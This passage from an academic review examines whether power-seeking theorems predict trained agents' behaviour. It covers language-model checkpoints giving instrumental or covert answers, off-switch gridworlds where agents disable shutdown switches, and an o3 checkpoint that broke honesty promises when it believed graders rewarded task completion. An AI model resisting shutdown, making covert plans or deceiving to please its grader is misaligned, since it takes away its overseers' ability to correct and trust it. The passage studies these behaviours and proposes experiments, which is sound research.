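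The judges also disagreed most at the peak, on 45% of the answers. Two judges who each labelled 46% of answers as instrumental at random would agree about half the time, so 55% agreement is barely better than chance. The size of the drop also depends on the cut-off. GPT-4o's average score fell by about a quarter, from 0.303 after SFT to 0.224 for the final model, whereas the rate of instrumental answers fell by more than half.

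The same comparison on the larger OLMo-3-32B-Think gave 35.5% after SFT and 22.4% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues call this result preliminary because they did not test any checkpoints in between. Without the DPO checkpoint, it is unclear how much of the change came from reinforcement learning.

### How the scenarios affect the answers

Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 of the 76 InstrumentalEval scenarios as harmful in tone, while others describe good causes. Every checkpoint answered the same scenarios, so tone could explain the trend only if the model's response to it changed during training. The researchers found that the effect of harmful tone was small and changed direction from checkpoint to checkpoint. Tone and two other features of the framing together explained about 15% of the variation in scores.

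They then used a statistical method to remove from the scores any linear pattern that predicts a scenario's tone. The average score at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places. This result may have been guaranteed, because the averages could not have changed if they were subtracted before the method was applied.

A more serious problem is that some scenarios nearly ask for the behaviour. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for its plans, including "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", and whether it would consider subtle approaches. A model that suggests a covert plan may simply be answering the question. The large effect of Hoscilowicz's suffixes also suggests that the scores depend heavily on what the model infers the user wants. Later RLVR may have changed how the model interprets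 such prompts without changing any goal.

The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, or roughly 750 words, could also matter. If the later checkpoints reasoned for longer, more of their answers would have been cut off before reaching a plan, and a judge would find less to object to. Comparing answer lengths across checkpoints would show whether this happened.

Alparslan and colleagues conclude only that, for this model family, test and judge, the final checkpoint gives fewer instrumental answers than the SFT checkpoint. They caution against taking this as evidence that models trained with RLVR are broadly safe, and note that the answers do not show whether a model has an instrumental goal. Fewer answers about pretending to be aligned could mean that the model reasons this way less often, or that it is less likely to write such reasoning down. They suggest, without testing either explanation, that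 training on mathematics or code that can be checked gives a model little incentive to gather resources or resist shutdown, and that RLVR may narrow the range of answers a model gives.

Reinforcement learning can increase a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards, which is related to power-seeking but different from it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) covers an early and a late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3, in a run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on invented documents about what its graders reward, then gave it coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that graders reward completing the task, and 9% if they said that graders reward honesty. Both sets of documents reduced the early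 checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its previous level. The results show that a decline in one tendency need not extend to others.

### The gap to the theorems

The theorems are about most reward functions, but these experiments vary the reward very little. Each network in the text games learned from a single set of points chosen by the game's author, and OLMo-3 learned from rewards for answering its training prompts well. Neither experiment can show how agents would behave under most reward functions.

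Language models also begin reinforcement learning with habits learned from human writing, which contains many characters who scheme to survive. OLMo-3 gave instrumental answers to a quarter of the scenarios before any reinforcement learning. In their argument about trained agents, Krakovna and Kramar assume that every goal compatible with training is equally likely, which is hard to defend for models pretrained on human text.

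The scenarios also lack the states that the theorems require. Writing a plan to avoid shutdown does not keep a model running longer, and the model's training reward depended on its answers, not on how long it ran. The theorems therefore do not imply that RLVR should raise or lower the rate, so the fall to 11.8% does not test them.

The text games come closer because each has a finite number of scenes, and choices in one scene affect which others the player can reach. Researchers could randomly reassign the points among a game's achievements many times, retrain the network after each reassignment, and check whether it tends to choose actions that keep more endings within reach. This would give each trained network a different goal and replace the power labels with a count of reachable endings.

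## What these experiments can and cannot show

Three claims link the theorems to trained agents: the environment has the necessary symmetry, optimal policies for most reward functions in such an environment keep options open, and trained policies also keep options open. The last column of the table shows which claim each experiment or analysis bears on.

| Environment and study | Agents | Reward functions | Measure | Result | Claim |
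|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state example, Turner and colleagues | Exact solutions | All those with uniform rewards | Share that favours each direction | Right 47%, left 29%, terminal state 24% | Optimal policies |
| Mazes, Harris and Suo | Exact solutions | Random samples | POWER of each state | Highest at junctions for short-sighted agents, in central cells for far-sighted ones | Optimal policies, but only the value of positions |
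| Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli | Ideal agents, by proof | All permutations of four item values | Whether the agent leaves the first room | At least three times as many permutations favour leaving | Symmetry and optimal policies |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues | Trained networks | Two: exploration bonus with and without the score | Rooms reached | Up to all 24 | Trained policies, but both rewards directly favour leaving |
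| 54 games and simulations, Burda and colleagues | Trained networks | One: curiosity | Game score, episode length | Agents avoided dying | Trained policies, for one goal |
| Robot arm and shelves, Ecoffet and colleagues | Trained networks | Four: one per shelf | Object on the chosen shelf | Go-Explore 99%; PPO never found the reward | None, as no shelf offers more options |
| Hopper recordings, Li and colleagues | Trained networks | Four: true, zero, random, negated | Steps before falling | 1,000 with zero reward, 808 with the true one (ATAC, medium recordings) | None, as pessimism explains it |
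| Warehouse, Leike and colleagues | Trained networks | One | Pressing the button | A2C learned to, Rainbow did not | Trained policies, for one reward |
| Off-switch level, *Conservative Agency* | Trained tables | One | Disabling the switch | The ordinary agent disabled it | Trained policies, for one reward |
| Shutdown-delay button, Thornley and colleagues | Trained tables | One in the main gridworld | Pressing the button | Probability close to 1 for ordinary agents | Trained policies, for one reward |
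| Shutdown-delay button, Cullen and colleagues | Trained networks | Coins, in varying layouts | Neutrality | 0 for ordinary networks | Trained policies, but without a count of presses |
| Supervisor, Balogh | Trained networks | One | Disabling the supervisor | Frequent if she ends the episode, almost never if she corrects the mistake | Trained policies, for one reward |
| SafeLife, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* | Trained networks | One per task, four tasks | Damage to green patterns | The penalty cut it to between 28% and about 75% | None |
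| Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues | Trained networks | One | Description of behaviour | Agents collected all the surplus keys | None, as surplus keys add no useful options |
| Text games, Mujtaba and colleagues | Trained networks | One per game, ten games | Power labels | 164, against 100 for random choices | Trained policies, loosely |
| Written scenarios, Alparslan and colleagues | A language model at 16 checkpoints | One training run | Share of answers judged instrumental | 25.0% after imitation training, 11.8% at the end | None |

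Studies that cover many reward functions use exact solutions or proofs, while studies of trained agents mostly use one reward function per environment. Nobody seems to have published a study that trains deep networks on many sampled reward functions in Atari games, Procgen levels or a gridworld. Several features of the existing experiments also make their results hard to interpret.

### Weak agents and random choices

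An agent may fail to keep its options open because it cannot reach them, as happens with DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. A researcher who trained DQN on a hundred sets of item values and found it in the first room every time would learn about its exploration but very little about power-seeking.

An experimenter can check whether an algorithm can learn to reach each outcome by rewarding one outcome at a time and training a new agent on each. Ecoffet and colleagues did this with a task in which the agent had to put an object on a particular shelf. PPO never put the object on any shelf, so its behaviour under random rewards for the shelves would be uninformative. Go-Explore passed the check and would be suitable for such a test.

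The opposite mistake is to credit an agent with a goal it lacks, because a rule that picks an ending at random also tends to favour the larger set of endings. Turner and Tadepalli point out that in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent heading for a randomly chosen final screen would usually leave the first room, whatever the reward function. Their theorem therefore predicts a high rate of leaving both for agents that pursue their rewards and for some that ignore them.

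Keys and Chests has the same problem. An agent that picked its ending at random would also collect surplus keys, so collecting a few is no sign that an agent cares about keys. Collecting every key is much better evidence, because an agent picking at random would rarely do so.

The random baseline in the text games picks random actions, not random endings. Researchers could also compute how much power an agent would accumulate by heading for a random ending.

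### The choice of environments and rewards

Most experimenters who studied shutdown built environments in which staying on was obviously useful. In Thornley and colleagues' main gridworld, for example, delaying shutdown gives access to the best coin. These experiments show what agents do when they have an incentive to stay on, but they don't estimate how often that incentive exists, which is needed to predict how agents will behave in environments not designed to test this.

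Krakovna and Kramar prove that agents are likely to avoid shutdown in a particular kind of new situation, but Thorstad notes that they do not argue that such situations are common, a gap the experiments share. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict what agents do if they have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. In the off-switch gridworlds, the agent gains only some extra time, so by his argument these experiments may understate the tendency to seek power. A program could at least measure how common the symmetry is in small environments by generating random gridworlds and checking, for each pair of actions, whether the options after one contain a copy of the options after the other.

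The sampled rewards also differ from the ones engineers write, though sparsity is not the main difficulty. Suppose an agent chooses between one outcome and a group of three. If the four rewards are independent draws, the best outcome is in the group for 3/4 of reward functions. The fraction is the same if an engineer gives a reward of 1 to one randomly chosen outcome and 0 to the others.

The figure changes if the outcomes in the group are similar. An engineer who cares only about whether a robot finishes its job will give the same reward to three outcomes that differ only in where the robot parks afterwards. The group then offers one distinct reward instead of three, so it beats the single outcome only half the time. Similarly, counting screens that differ only in the score inflates the majority for leaving the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Thorstad's Dreamland example relies on the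 same weakness.

Engineers can also penalise the means an agent uses to reach its goal. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He distinguishes the claim that power would help agents with many different goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Independent random rewards seldom attach a large penalty specifically to disabling a switch, so a count based on them does not cover agents that have learned an aversion to doing so. The single rewards in the off-switch gridworlds also omit this aversion. In *Conservative Agency*, the penalty for disabling the switch is part of a score hidden from the agent.

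A count also cannot show whether avoiding shutdown is bad. In an example from Turner and Tadepalli, people want a robotic cartographer to keep itself from being deactivated.

### Goals that fit the training reward

Each trained agent learned from a reward that somebody chose, and that reward probably shaped its preferences in situations it had not encountered in training, though how it did so is an open question.

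Krakovna and Kramar assume that training shapes an agent's goal only within the training data, and that it picks at random, with equal probability, among the goals that fit that data. Their proof swaps the shutdown state's reward with that of a state that the agent can revisit. The swap always turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that does not if the discounted number of visits to the other state is greater than 1. If the agent needs ten steps to reach that state and can then stay there, γ has to be above about 0.82. If n states meet this condition, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that do not, and no two goals share a partner. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative, which favours staying on, as explained in the discussion of how training scores a death.

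The conclusion does not require the goals to be exactly equally likely. If each partner is at least r times as likely as the goal it came from, then by the same counting, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is at least nr/(1 + nr). With nine states, this bound is 90% if the partners are equally likely, 82% if they are half as likely, and 8% if they are a hundredth as likely. So the disagreement about the assumption is mainly about the size of r.

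In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues, in effect, that r is small. He imagines a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and now comes across an unattended albino snake. If every goal that fits past experience were equally likely, the person would have at most a one-half chance of walking away, and that chance would fall with each additional way of misbehaving. People do not act like this, and Thorstad argues that leading AI systems do not either, because they learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. An agent could similarly learn to honour shutdown requests, especially urgent ones that come with good reasons.

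He also points out that "equally likely" needs a definition when infinitely many reward functions fit the training data. He suggests that one natural choice is to bound the rewards and round them so that the set is finite. An experimenter who wanted to sample from the set would have to choose a definition, and that choice could affect the answer.

Thorstad grants that AI systems still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations and that their training may include too few shutdown requests. He thinks these worries are reasonable but that the proof does not support them.

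The experiments support him on one point. If training picked at random among the goals that fit the training data, agents trained in CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level should behave in many different ways once the coin is elsewhere. Instead, they generally still ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues also saw consistent behaviour across training runs in Keys and Chests. Training evidently constrains what agents do in new situations, even in small networks without any knowledge of the world.

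Even if training constrains an agent's goals, it does not follow that it constrains them in the direction people want. The key collector had learned that keys are generally worth fetching, and applying this gave the wrong result. Thorstad replies that systems trained on large amounts of text would not make this mistake, and reports that GPT-4o told him that hoarding keys would be counterproductive. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of the right strategy may differ from what it does after reinforcement learning on a particular reward. Uniform choice among goals looks like a poor model of training, but the value of r for shutdown is an empirical question that the experiments in the table leave open.

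Describing what an agent has learned as a reward function is also a problem because, as Turner cautions, a network trained on a reward might not pursue it in new situations. Turner and Tadepalli admit in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals.

They speculate that a very capable agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that a different reward would instil different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Their prediction that advanced training will produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions rests on both this speculation and the theorem.

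Retargetability can hold even if the trained agents have no goals, because the definition requires only that permuting the reward changes where the agents end up in the right way. An experimenter can therefore test it by training agents and recording where they go, without first settling whether they have goals.

### The missing experiment

A direct test needs a small environment where the exact answer is known. For example, an agent might start at a fork with two doors, unable to wait there or go back through a door. One door leads to a single terminal state and the other leads to three, all the same number of steps from the start. The experimenter draws each terminal state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, trains a new network on those rewards, and repeats this many times.

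An optimal agent goes to whichever terminal state has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, so the agent takes the three-state door for 3/4 of reward functions. An agent that moves at random takes it half the time. The number of reward functions needed to tell these rates apart, with 90% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, is approximately

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 1.28 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / (0.75 − 0.5)]² = 37.7

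or 38 after rounding up. This uses the normal approximation, which is slightly optimistic for such a small sample. An exact binomial test has about 87% power with 38 reward functions and first reaches 90% with 42. With 42, the result would be significant if the networks took the three-state door at least 28 times.

The door count alone cannot distinguish an agent that pursues its reward from one that picks a terminal state at random, because both take the three-state door 3/4 of the time. The experimenter should also compare each network with the exact solution for the same rewards:

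| Agent | Takes the three-state door | Takes the same door as the exact solution | Reaches the best terminal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Picks a terminal state at random | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Moves at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always takes the three-state door, then moves at random | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Picks the door with the higher average reward, then the best state behind it | 50% | 75% | 75% |

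Any rule that ignores the reward reaches the best state only a quarter of the time, so the last column separates those rules from the ones that respond to reward. Comparing agents with the exact solution also removes some of the luck in which reward functions are sampled, since in most samples of 42 the optimal agent would take the three-state door between 26 and 37 times. The experimenter could instead choose four different reward values and train on all 24 ways of assigning them to the terminal states. Exactly 18 of these favour the three-state door, and the test would then match the permutations in the theorems.

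Each reward function needs several networks trained with different random seeds. Turner and Tadepalli treat training as producing a probability distribution over policies, and a single network is one draw from it. But the extra networks do not count as extra reward functions. The five networks Balogh trained in each condition shared the same rewards, so they count as one reward function. With five seeds each, 42 reward functions give 210 networks, but the sample size for the main claim is still 42.

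Saving checkpoints during training would show how the preference develops. A new network acts more or less at random, so the rate should start near one half. With a method like PPO, it could stay there for a while, because the network first learns the value of each door under its own nearly random behaviour. The three-state door is then worth the average of its three rewards, and the average of three uniform draws exceeds a fourth draw exactly half the time. For a quarter of reward functions, the single state is better than the average of the other three but worse than the best of them. A network that settled on the single state early in training would get those cases wrong.

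If the tendency to take the three-state door appeared only after the network had become good at choosing among the states behind it, that would support Turner and Tadepalli's expectation that more capable algorithms are more retargetable. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that if a learning process converges to one that favours the larger set, it will itself favour that set after some finite amount of training. Checkpoints could show how long this takes.

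Two further controls would catch mistakes in the set-up. Networks may turn one way more often for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experimenter should swap the two doors in half of the runs. In a version with the same number of terminal states behind each door, agents should choose each door half the time.

A network would probably solve the basic version easily, so the experiment would do little more than confirm the exact solution. It would be more informative if the three states were harder to find. Moving them further away would lower the optimal rate itself, because discounting makes distant rewards worth less. If they are k steps further away than the single state, the optimal rate is 0.75 × γᵏ, which at γ = 0.99 is 68% for ten extra steps and 50% for forty. A better design would put the three states on the far side of a maze and the single state at the end of a plain corridor of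 the same length. The optimal rate would then still be 75%, so any shortfall would come from what the network had failed to learn.

A variant could test the assumption that training picks goals at random. The experimenter would train many networks on a single reward function, in levels with no off switch, and then place them in an unfamiliar level with an off switch and nine rooms, all equally far away. If Krakovna and Kramar's assumption is right, at least 90% of the networks should avoid the off switch and spread roughly evenly across the nine rooms. If training produces consistent habits instead, most of the networks should go to the same place, which could be a room or the off switch.
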